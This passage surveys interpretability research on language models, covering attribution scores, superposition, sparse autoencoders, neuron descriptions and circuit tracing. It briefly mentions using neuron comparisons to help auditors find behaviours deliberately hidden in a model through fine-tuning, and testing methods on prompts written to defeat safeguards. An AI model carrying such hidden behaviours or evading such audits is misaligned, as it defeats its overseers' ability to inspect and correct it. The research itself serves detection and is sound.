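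*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for faithful scores, and the standard methods fail one or the other. The scores should predict the effect of editing the text, and the edited text should resemble the kind of text used in training. Gradients fail the first condition because they describe infinitesimal changes, while people replace whole words. Methods that delete words make real edits but fail the second condition, because they leave gaps in the text that may make the model behave oddly. Developers can solve this by including text with masked words in the training data, but then the method is no longer purely post-hoc.

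The guarantees of Shapley values also assume that the same input always produces the same output, but language models usually generate text partly at random. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows that some of the guarantees can fail for this reason, depending on how an engineer implements the method.

Tests of faithfulness can be misleading. One common test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and checks how close the model's output stays to the original. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that this favours methods that score every word highly. If a method scores all ten words of a sentence at 0.9, the test keeps nine on average, so the output hardly changes even though the scores don't show which words matter. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that the test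 keeps the same number of words on average for every method. In their experiments with Llama and Mistral models, no method was consistently best at finding words that were enough to preserve the output. Their own method did well on the reverse test, which removes the high-scoring words.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building models for which they already know the right answer. *XAI-Units* (2025) does this with language models fine-tuned to respond to triggers in the text. Of the five methods tested, the best two were Shapley values and removing each part of the text in turn to see what changes, though Shapley values took about ten times as long. Integrated gradients are poorly suited to text because the straight line from the baseline to the input passes through points that don't correspond to any word.

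A method that gets the most important words right may still be unreliable about the rest. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) examines a small language model that classified the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Shapley values correctly ranked "confusing" and "fun" as the most influential words, but usually ranked "plot" and "but" incorrectly.

When a model reasons step by step, its input comes to include text it has generated, so a number in the question may affect the answer only through an intermediate calculation. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence through this intermediate text as well as directly from the question. In tests on two question-answering datasets, this improved all five basic methods in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. The average gain on mathematics problems was 16%. These tests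 also alter the input text, so the doubts about unnatural text apply to them too.

### Shortcuts that attributions exposed

Despite these problems, attributions have helped people find real faults in models. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues studied an image classifier that was good at recognising horses. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output backwards through a model and divides it among the pixels. The high scores were on a source tag, a line of text in the corner of the image, rather than on the horse. About a fifth of the horse photographs in the dataset had this tag. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

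"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier deliberately trained to rely on a shortcut. It learned to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and LIME highlighted the snow. Mathematicians also used a kind of attribution to find the three properties in the theorem about knots.

In each of these cases, it took edited images, a planted fault or a proof to establish that the scores were right. The scores were still useful because they showed where to look. But we can't tell from these successes how many shortcuts attributions miss. If a classifier relied on a tag but the tag's scores were near zero, as f's are at (1, 1), nobody would think to edit the tag out.

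People who already suspect a particular shortcut may not need attributions to test for it. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray and calculate how many times someone would have to run the network with those pixels altered to find out whether its output depends on them. About 20,000 runs would detect a dependence more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The calculation assumes a limit on how fast the output can change, and it counts the output as dependent on the watermark if changing the pixels by 5% can shift the output by more than 1%. This is a lot of computation for one question, but it provides a guarantee that SHAP and integrated gradients cannot.

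### Whether the methods are at fault

Defenders of attribution can reply that the failures come from using a method for a question it was never meant to address. Günther and colleagues say something similar when they deny that "bad" algorithms caused the negative findings. On the pluralist view of explanation that Schuster and Boge defend, the four methods don't contradict one another about f. Its output does fall if either input rises slightly above 1, and there is also no overall difference between f(1, 1) and f(0, 0) to divide between the inputs.

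This is a good defence of the mathematics, and it explains most of the worked examples in which scores seem wrong. It doesn't excuse guided backpropagation, whose maps hardly depended on the network in the original tests. These methods also rarely answer the questions users have. A refused applicant wants to know what would have changed the decision, not how to divide up the difference between their score and the average. Once someone has stated the applicant's question precisely, the most reliable way to answer it is often to change the application and run the network again.

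Accepting the defence means conceding a good deal about internal opacity, because Shapley values depend only on a model's outputs. With a baseline of (0, 0), or an average over the four cases, they are identical for f and g at every input made up of 0s and 1s, although one network counts its inputs and the other compares them. The networks' gradients can differ at values between 0 and 1. At (0.9, 0.8), for example, they are −1 and −1 for f, but 1 and −1 for g. Someone who had only the gradients would still have to work out what the hidden neurons compute.

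## Whether neurons and learned features have readable meanings

The hidden neurons of f and g show how each network works. In a network with billions of parameters, looking at neurons helps only if they, or some other parts, have meanings a person can state. People could then study the network part by part without holding all of it in mind. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this property decomposability and argue that nobody can reverse-engineer a network without something like it.

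Early results suggested that parts of a neural network could have readable meanings. According to a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers who visualised the filters of an image network in 2014 saw edge detectors in the early layers and detectors of more complex patterns deeper in. Others soon found neurons in language networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. This work grew into mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside a network.

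### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The most famous example is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions a 2013 study of vision models in which single neurons seemed no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons.

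Language models looked worse in two 2023 attempts to score their neurons, as Cammarata recalls. In Anthropic's study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

The leading explanation was superposition: a layer stores more learned features than it has neurons, by giving each feature a direction that partly overlaps with the others. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with colours. Suppose a layer has only two numbers to represent a mixture of red, green and blue. It can use three directions, 120 degrees apart:

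red = (1, 0), green = (−1/2, √3/2), blue = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The layer's activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the amount of that colour. A later layer can recover the amounts by taking the dot product of the activations with each direction and applying ReLU. The recovered amounts are x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x lists the true amounts, W has the three directions as its columns, and the bias b is zero here.

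For pure red, the activations are (1, 0). The weighted sums are 1 for red and −1/2 for each of the other two, and ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros, so the recovered amounts are exactly right. The −1/2s are called interference and result from the overlap. With red and green both fully on, the activations are (1/2, √3/2) and the recovered amounts are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which is the right pair of colours at half strength. With all three fully on, the activations cancel to (0, 0), so white has the same activations as black. Dark red, with amounts (1/3, 0, 0), also has the same activations as salmon, with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3).

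So the scheme works only if few features are on at once, a condition called sparsity. The scheme also makes both numbers polysemantic. The first goes up for red and down for green or blue, so on its own it doesn't stand for any single colour.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually on, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was off 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. The number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger layers have room for far more features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, if the directions are chosen well,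 any combination of active features can be recovered from a layer of d neurons, as long as the number active is at most on the order of √d. For a layer of 10,000 neurons, √d is 100.

Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. If two neurons represented red as (1, 1) and blue as (1, −1), both would respond to both colours, but there would be only two features in two dimensions, and a simple change of axes would separate them. Superposition matters for opacity because a network that relies on it has more features to understand than neurons, and nobody can find those features by going through the neurons one at a time.

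### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition. It rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features chosen from a large set. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations, z gives the strength of each learned feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The columns of W_dec are the features' directions. Training minimises the average of

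‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the strengths. The weight λ sets how much accuracy to give up for fewer active features. Some newer versions instead keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero.

In the colour example, an autoencoder with the right three directions could reconstruct the activations (1/3, 0) perfectly as either dark red or salmon. The strengths add up to 1/3 for dark red and 7/3 for salmon, so the penalty favours dark red. This is the correct answer only if the original colour was sparse, which nobody can check from the activations alone.

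In small language models, the method found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology. Anthropic and OpenAI then applied it to the production models Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When researchers amplified this feature far beyond its usual range, the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, an overview of its early work on the method, reports that such features are largely the same in different models. It adds that researchers can change how finely they see the model by changing the number of features.

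An autoencoder can have millions of features, so researchers use language models to label them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. One model reads the passages where a feature is most active and writes a description of the feature. A judge model then gets the description and some new passages with certain words marked, and picks out the marked words that actually activate the feature. If it does much better than chance, the description counts as good. This is a kind of simulatability test, with a language model in place of the person.

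A good description of every feature would still leave out whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. To measure this, researchers replace the model's real activations with the reconstruction and see how much the loss rises. The common score divides this rise by the rise from replacing the activations with zeros. Almost any reconstruction looks good by this score, because zeros ruin the model. For example, if a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.1 with the reconstruction and 12.0 with zeros, the score is 0.1/10, or 1%, and the autoencoder seems to have captured nearly everything.

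A stricter measure is how much training computation the rise in loss would undo. When Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI put an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4 in 2024, GPT-4's loss rose to about that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The features therefore missed much of what the last 90% of the computation had achieved.

### Features of networks that have learned nothing

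The sanity check that Adebayo and colleagues devised for saliency maps, which compares a trained model with a randomized one, can also be applied to autoencoders. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random parameters. In many settings, especially for the larger models, descriptions of features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. But scores fell to near chance in a control that gave each word a new random code every time it appeared.

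Their explanation is that text is already sparse, since any particular word or topic is absent from most passages, and a random network may largely preserve this structure. Features of the random networks tended to respond to one or a few words, while features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range. A description such as "fires on the word Tuesday" can therefore be accurate without revealing anything the network learned. The scores measure whether a feature is easy to describe, which is only part of what people want to know.

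Korznikov and colleagues tested whether autoencoders could recover known features. They generated artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as in real text. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, though they explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth kind, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, it recovered 99.9%.

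Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders on real language models with versions that had some parts fixed at random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones. They also worked nearly as well for picking out known concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and slightly better for making targeted edits to the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

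This undermines the scores, but trained features may still be meaningful. One restricted version let each direction move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) That leaves room for a good deal of learning, because such a direction can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to the starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1).

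The features also depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. Only 30% of the features were shared. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's report that features are largely universal, but both can be true if the shared features are the ones researchers most often notice.

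### Many learned features are neurons

If learned features are this fragile, interpreting the original neurons looks more appealing. In a language model, these neurons sit in layers called MLPs, which alternate with attention layers that carry information between words. Every layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (September 2026) still described MLP neurons as "densely entangled" and replacement networks such as sparse autoencoders as the dominant remedy.

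Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined what transcoders had learned. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so it can replace the layer. Across 13 publicly available transcoders, many features closely matched a single neuron, both in what activated them and in what they added to the output. In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, these features accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activity, with the highest share in the largest model. They were much rarer in early layers.

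The neuron copies were also the most trustworthy features. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how closely a transcoder's response to tiny changes in its input matches the real layer's, where 1 is a perfect match. One transcoder scored about 0.3. Its neuron copies alone scored the same, while all its other features together scored about 0.05. When they trained transcoders with a million features from two random starting points, only 22,000 features appeared in both. That is close to 20,480, the number of neurons in the layer if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately.

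That way of counting comes from the form of a modern neuron's activation, which is usually a product, a = σ(g)·u, where g and u are two weighted sums of the inputs and σ is a smooth relative of ReLU. With g = 4 and u = 3, the activation is about 11.8. With g = 4 and u = −3, it is about −11.8. With g = −4, it is close to zero unless u is large. A strongly negative activation requires different inputs from a strongly positive one and has the opposite effect on the output, so it makes sense to describe them separately. Researchers call the two activations the neuron's poles.

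Neurons do better than transcoder features on some measures and worse on others. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each layer and trained a small correction. This kept the model's predictions closer to the original's than transcoders did, but reconstructed each layer's output less accurately. Of 1,500 common two-word phrases, 75.6% had a transcoder feature that was most active on text containing the phrase, while almost none had such a neuron. When Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active in one layer, none of them devoted to red, but transcoder features that mixed two to four neurons did mean "red". In this case, the meaning belonged to a combination of neurons, as the superposition hypothesis predicts, although Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents such features.

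### Cammarata's case against superposition

In an October 2026 essay, Cammarata argued that researchers had misdiagnosed superposition from the start. Cammarata had helped find its original example, an InceptionV1 circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over a set of dog neurons. The researchers had assumed that later neurons would recover the car feature from this combination. Cammarata re-examined the circuit and found that none of them do, and knows of no other published circuit with this structure.

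The more important evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, where almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same training data, but with the kind of architectural improvements that engineers have since adopted to help deep layers learn. After retraining, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, whereas superposition would predict neurons that combine unrelated things.

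If this is right, a network's size doesn't predict how readable its single neurons are. Two networks of the same size can differ enormously, and a network 300 times larger need not be any less readable. The result suggests that engineers can sometimes get readable neurons without giving up performance, since the changes were meant to improve learning. But it concerns image networks, where people can see what a neuron responds to, and it doesn't show that every network of the older kind has readable neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that in AlexNet, another early image network, the main directions of variation in the activations are more complete and easier to interpret than the neurons.

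Cammarata estimates that 90% of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent polysemanticity to neurons' jobs expanding during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Other cases come from poor tools. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated jobs because the tool analyzed only the preceding text and left out the next word, "boat".

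Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing. Knowing the history of the "iy" neuron makes its behaviour less arbitrary but does not shorten the description, because someone who wants to predict when it fires still has to remember both "iy" and "do it yourself", just as they would if the two were unrelated.

### Describing neurons and switching them off

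A companion paper from Goodfire, where Cammarata works, followed on November 10. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, known as experts. When the researchers ablated the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations for each token, the loss rose by only 2.9%.

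They call this effect modest. A scaling law that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 makes loss roughly proportional to computation to the power −0.05. Under that law, cutting the training computation by a little over 40% would also raise loss by 2.9%. Newer models follow somewhat different curves, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the weak activations contribute something.

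Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. A model also used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations word by word. When the neuron was ablated, substituting these simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible substitute could repair. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

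The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is easy to rule out. A neuron for Colorado would pass even with the description "American places". Suppose also that a neuron fires strongly in 1 passage out of 100, and that the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires strongly and when it doesn't. In 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly pick 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires strongly, but also 495 where it doesn't, so more than four in five of its picks would be wrong. The simulation is a better test of faithfulness because it checks whether the description contains the information the rest of the network needs from the neuron.

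The paper also makes a more cautious claim than Cammarata's essay. It says that most neurons have one computational role that matters far more than any other, but that some are genuinely polysemantic. The descriptions work best for the strongest activations, which are also the ones the model depends on most. Shabalin and Piotrowski similarly found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but noticeably harder over their full range.

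### What a neuron contributes

An active MLP neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. A neuron might therefore respond to unrelated inputs and still contribute only one thing. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published through Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons add. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for a question about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and for a question about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", though it would seem polysemantic if judged only by the inputs it responds to.

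Shone and Dunlap used a lens to read what a neuron adds. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had developed this technique in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to identify the concepts a model is ready to put into words. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. What a neuron adds keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts are usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons mostly stand for concepts related to the fact.

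These findings remove some of the old reasons for giving up on interpreting neurons, but they only cover what a neuron contributes at one time. A neuron could still help with cats in one sentence and cars in the next. Knowing that a neuron adds "John" lets people predict its effect when it fires, but not when it will fire. The automated description of that neuron covered only its inputs and didn't mention John. A useful account would need to cover both what makes a neuron fire and what effect it has.

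*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses such accounts to detect harmful text, selecting neurons by what makes them fire and what they add. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which is a respectable result for a method that needs no labels or training. Amplifying the neurons steered the models about as well as trained methods did. Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning (additional training on a narrower set of examples) also helped an auditor find behaviours that someone had hidden in a model. These uses require descriptions that are right often enough for the task, but not a complete understanding of any neuron.

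Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposes a compromise in which something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. The residual stream needs more compression because every layer writes to it, and Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. This could explain why the neurons look readable while the residual stream they add to remains hard to read. It would also mean that autoencoders are still useful for the residual stream.

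### The number of neurons that matter

The figures from Tigges and colleagues on weak activations come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, November 28, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test measured how many neurons each model has to keep for each token if its loss may rise by 2.9%. Among the 17 dense models, which use all their neurons for every token, larger models needed a smaller share. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

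| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

inneratom-ai also qualifies the result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Tigges and colleagues had left one expert, which handles every token, untouched. Once those neurons count too, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule, not 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

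None of this contradicts Cammarata's claim about single neurons, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. The count of active neurons measures how much a person would have to take in. If each of the 286,000 neurons active for a single token had a perfect ten-word description, the descriptions would total nearly three million words, about as long as 30 novels. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, they would fill one or two novels.

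If most neurons have readable meanings, experts can inspect a language model piece by piece, and Zerilli was wrong to deny that deep networks are intelligible. The model is still not fathomable in Zerilli's sense, because nobody can take in all the relevant pieces at once, and on this evidence larger models are further from being fathomable. A network as a whole therefore seems to become more opaque as it grows, even if its individual neurons don't. How much this matters depends on how many neurons a question involves. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces particular behaviours to small sets of neurons, which is more manageable than accounting for every prediction to within 2.9%.

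### The choice of texts

All these results also depend on the texts that researchers feed to the models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to Goodfire from November 14, testingthewaters (2026) points out that one reason to look inside a model is to anticipate what it will do in unfamiliar situations. A description that works on ordinary documents may fail there. The post suggests testing the methods on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, rare tokens known to cause strange behaviour, the special instructions that developers emphasise in training, and prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards.

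This objection applies to autoencoder features as much as to neurons, and researchers can answer it only by running the tests. The second hidden neuron of f shows how a description can go wrong. "Fires only when both inputs are on" is correct for all four training cases, so a judge using it would predict the neuron's firing on them with 100% accuracy. But the neuron also fires when the inputs are 0.5 and 0.7, neither of which is fully on, because the total is 0.5 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.2.

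## Tracing the computation through circuits

To learn how the parts of a network work together, researchers look for circuits, which are small parts of the network that each carry out one identifiable computation. Knowing what each neuron or learned feature stands for is not enough. For example, a feature for Texas may be active when a language model names the Texan capital, but the model might produce the same answer without it. Researchers search for circuits mostly by changing activations and seeing how the output changes.

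### Swapping one activation for another

The simplest change is ablation, which switches a neuron off. Activation patching instead gives a neuron the value it has for a different input:

1. Choose two inputs that produce different outputs.
2. Run the network on both and record the activations.
3. Run it on one input again, but overwrite one neuron's activation with the value recorded for the other input.
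4. Let the later layers compute as usual and compare the outputs.

Take the network f with both inputs on. Its hidden activations are 2 and 1, so its output is 2 − 2·1 = 0. With only the first input on, the activations are 1 and 0 and the output is 1. Putting that 0 in place of the second neuron's activation at (1, 1) changes the output from 0 to 2, so the second neuron is what turns the output off. The network g, which compares its inputs, reacts differently to the same experiment:

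| Activation at (1, 1) replaced with its value at (1, 0) | Output of f | Output of g |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| First hidden neuron | −1 | 1 |
| Second hidden neuron | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Patching therefore separates two networks that have identical Shapley values on these inputs. But patching one neuron of f never produces the 1 that f outputs at (1, 0), because both neurons have to change together. Also, f never outputs 2 for inputs of 0 or 1, because its hidden activations are never 2 and 0 at once. An intervention can push a network into a state that no real input would produce, and its behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it normally works. To reduce this problem, researchers often use mean ablation, which sets a neuron to its average over a dataset instead of to zero. The second neuron of f averages 0.25 over the four cases, so mean ablation at (1, 1) gives 2 − 2·0.25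 = 1.5.

### A circuit for grammar

A large model has too many neurons to patch in every combination. Arora and colleagues therefore used a gradient-based method to estimate each neuron's effect on the output, kept the neurons with the highest scores, and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages. The task was subject-verb agreement. For example, after "The athlete that the managers like", Llama 3.1 8B should assign a higher probability to "does" than to "do", even though the nearest noun is plural.

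Let m be the score the model gives the right verb form minus the score it gives the wrong one. The faithfulness of a circuit, in a narrower sense than usual, is

(m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m for the whole model − m with everything ablated)

If m is 4 for the whole model, 3.8 with only the circuit intact, and 0 with everything ablated, faithfulness is 0.95. A companion score is computed with the circuit ablated and the rest intact. It should be close to 0; otherwise, neurons outside the circuit can do the same job.

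About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to control its choice of verb, and about 200 brought both scores close to perfect. Experiments on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters supported the same conclusions. Because these neurons are part of the model itself, the circuit has none of the approximation errors that sparse autoencoders introduce.

The circuit is small partly because the task is narrow. The score measures only the choice between two forms of one verb, and the ablated neurons' averages can still carry whatever the test sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The 200 neurons explain how the model chooses between singular and plural, but not how it determines that a verb should come next. In most of the models researchers have measured, keeping predictions nearly intact on ordinary text takes tens or hundreds of thousands of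 neurons per token.

### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method that traces one output back through a model to the words of the prompt. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram of active features and their effects on one another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build it as follows:

1. They train a replacement for the model's MLP layers, a transcoder whose features each read from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for a typical token.
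2. For the prompt they want to study, they add error nodes, which supply whatever the replacement gets wrong. They also copy the real model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words.
3. They draw an edge from each active feature to each later one that it affects. Its strength is the first feature's activation times the weight that connects the two.
4. They prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
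5. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
6. They change features in the real model and check whether the effects match the graph.

For f at (1, 1), the graph would have an edge of 2 × 1 = 2 from the counting neuron to the output and an edge of 1 × (−2) = −2 from the other neuron. These add up to 0, the correct output. But for g at (1, 1), both hidden neurons are off, so the graph would be empty. The neurons' inactivity is the whole reason for g's output, and a graph of active features can't show it. Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where some "can't answer" features have to be suppressed before the model will answer a question.

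Without its error nodes, the best version of the replacement predicted the same next token as an 18-layer research model on only about half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it left out prompts on which the model was more than 80% confident. With the error nodes, the outputs match exactly, but only because those nodes make up any difference. The match is therefore no evidence that the replacement works the way the model does, which is why the interventions matter.

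### How a model finds a state capital

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". It could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then to the state's capital, or through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of both. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate others that favour naming a capital. These two paths meet at features that favour "Austin", and there is also a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

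Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before testing this account. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the intermediate step. They suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California features from a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which is hard to explain if it relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

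Some of the other checks are weaker than they look because the interventions hold the model's activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so certain effects before that layer agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers. Arora and colleagues repeated the case study in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the original neurons. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as going from a city to its state, and could change the answer by steering them. The two studies thus found a similar two-step process in different models, using methods with different weaknesses.

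The results for addition were less clear. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path in Claude 3.5 Haiku that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit from 6 and 9. When they suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit is correct, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the remaining 9 twice. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed which features affect the last digit, but it didn't reliably predict what the digit would become.

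### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Ameisen and colleagues also measure how much of the influence on an output they can trace back to the words of the prompt rather than to error nodes, which nobody can interpret. In one representative graph for the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence came from the prompt and the other 39% from error nodes.

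Pruning the graph removes more of the computation. One score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features that are still in the graph. For a graph of how the model completes an acronym, the score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55, and 0.58 with 27. The simple diagrams in the case studies are smaller still. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score these diagrams, because they leave out uninteresting but necessary features, such as one that detects that the prompt is a maths problem.

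The largest gap in the graphs is attention. They take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between words but not why. If a multiple-choice question asks when the Second World War ended, and option B is 1945, the graph shows that the model answers "B" because certain features mark B as correct, but it doesn't show how the model settled on 1945. The graphs can also fail on unusual prompts, which are often the ones people most want to understand. When a user scrambled the letters of a request for malware, the model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the refusal back to its source.

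A graph also explains only one output, whereas internal opacity concerns why a network gives its outputs in general. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them. A mechanism traced in one sentence may therefore not be the one the model uses in another. They had more success finding general connections for the task of addition, where they could check every feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Even there, they had mislabelled some features when they relied only on examples of text. Barez and colleagues list incompleteness, scalability and generalisability among the field's open problems.

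### Why a circuit can explain more than an attribution

Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that such research can reduce opacity where methods such as LIME cannot. They adopt Humphreys's definition of opacity and count a network's working parts among the relevant elements. LIME and counterfactual explanations answer particular questions about particular outputs, but they don't show what those parts are or how they are organised. Kästner and Crook think that people need this knowledge to predict what a network will do in new situations, and that combining results from separate methods won't supply it.

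CLIP, a model that matches images with text, may classify an apple as a phone if someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on it. An attribution could highlight the label but wouldn't explain why CLIP relies on written words. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand and to predict for other objects.

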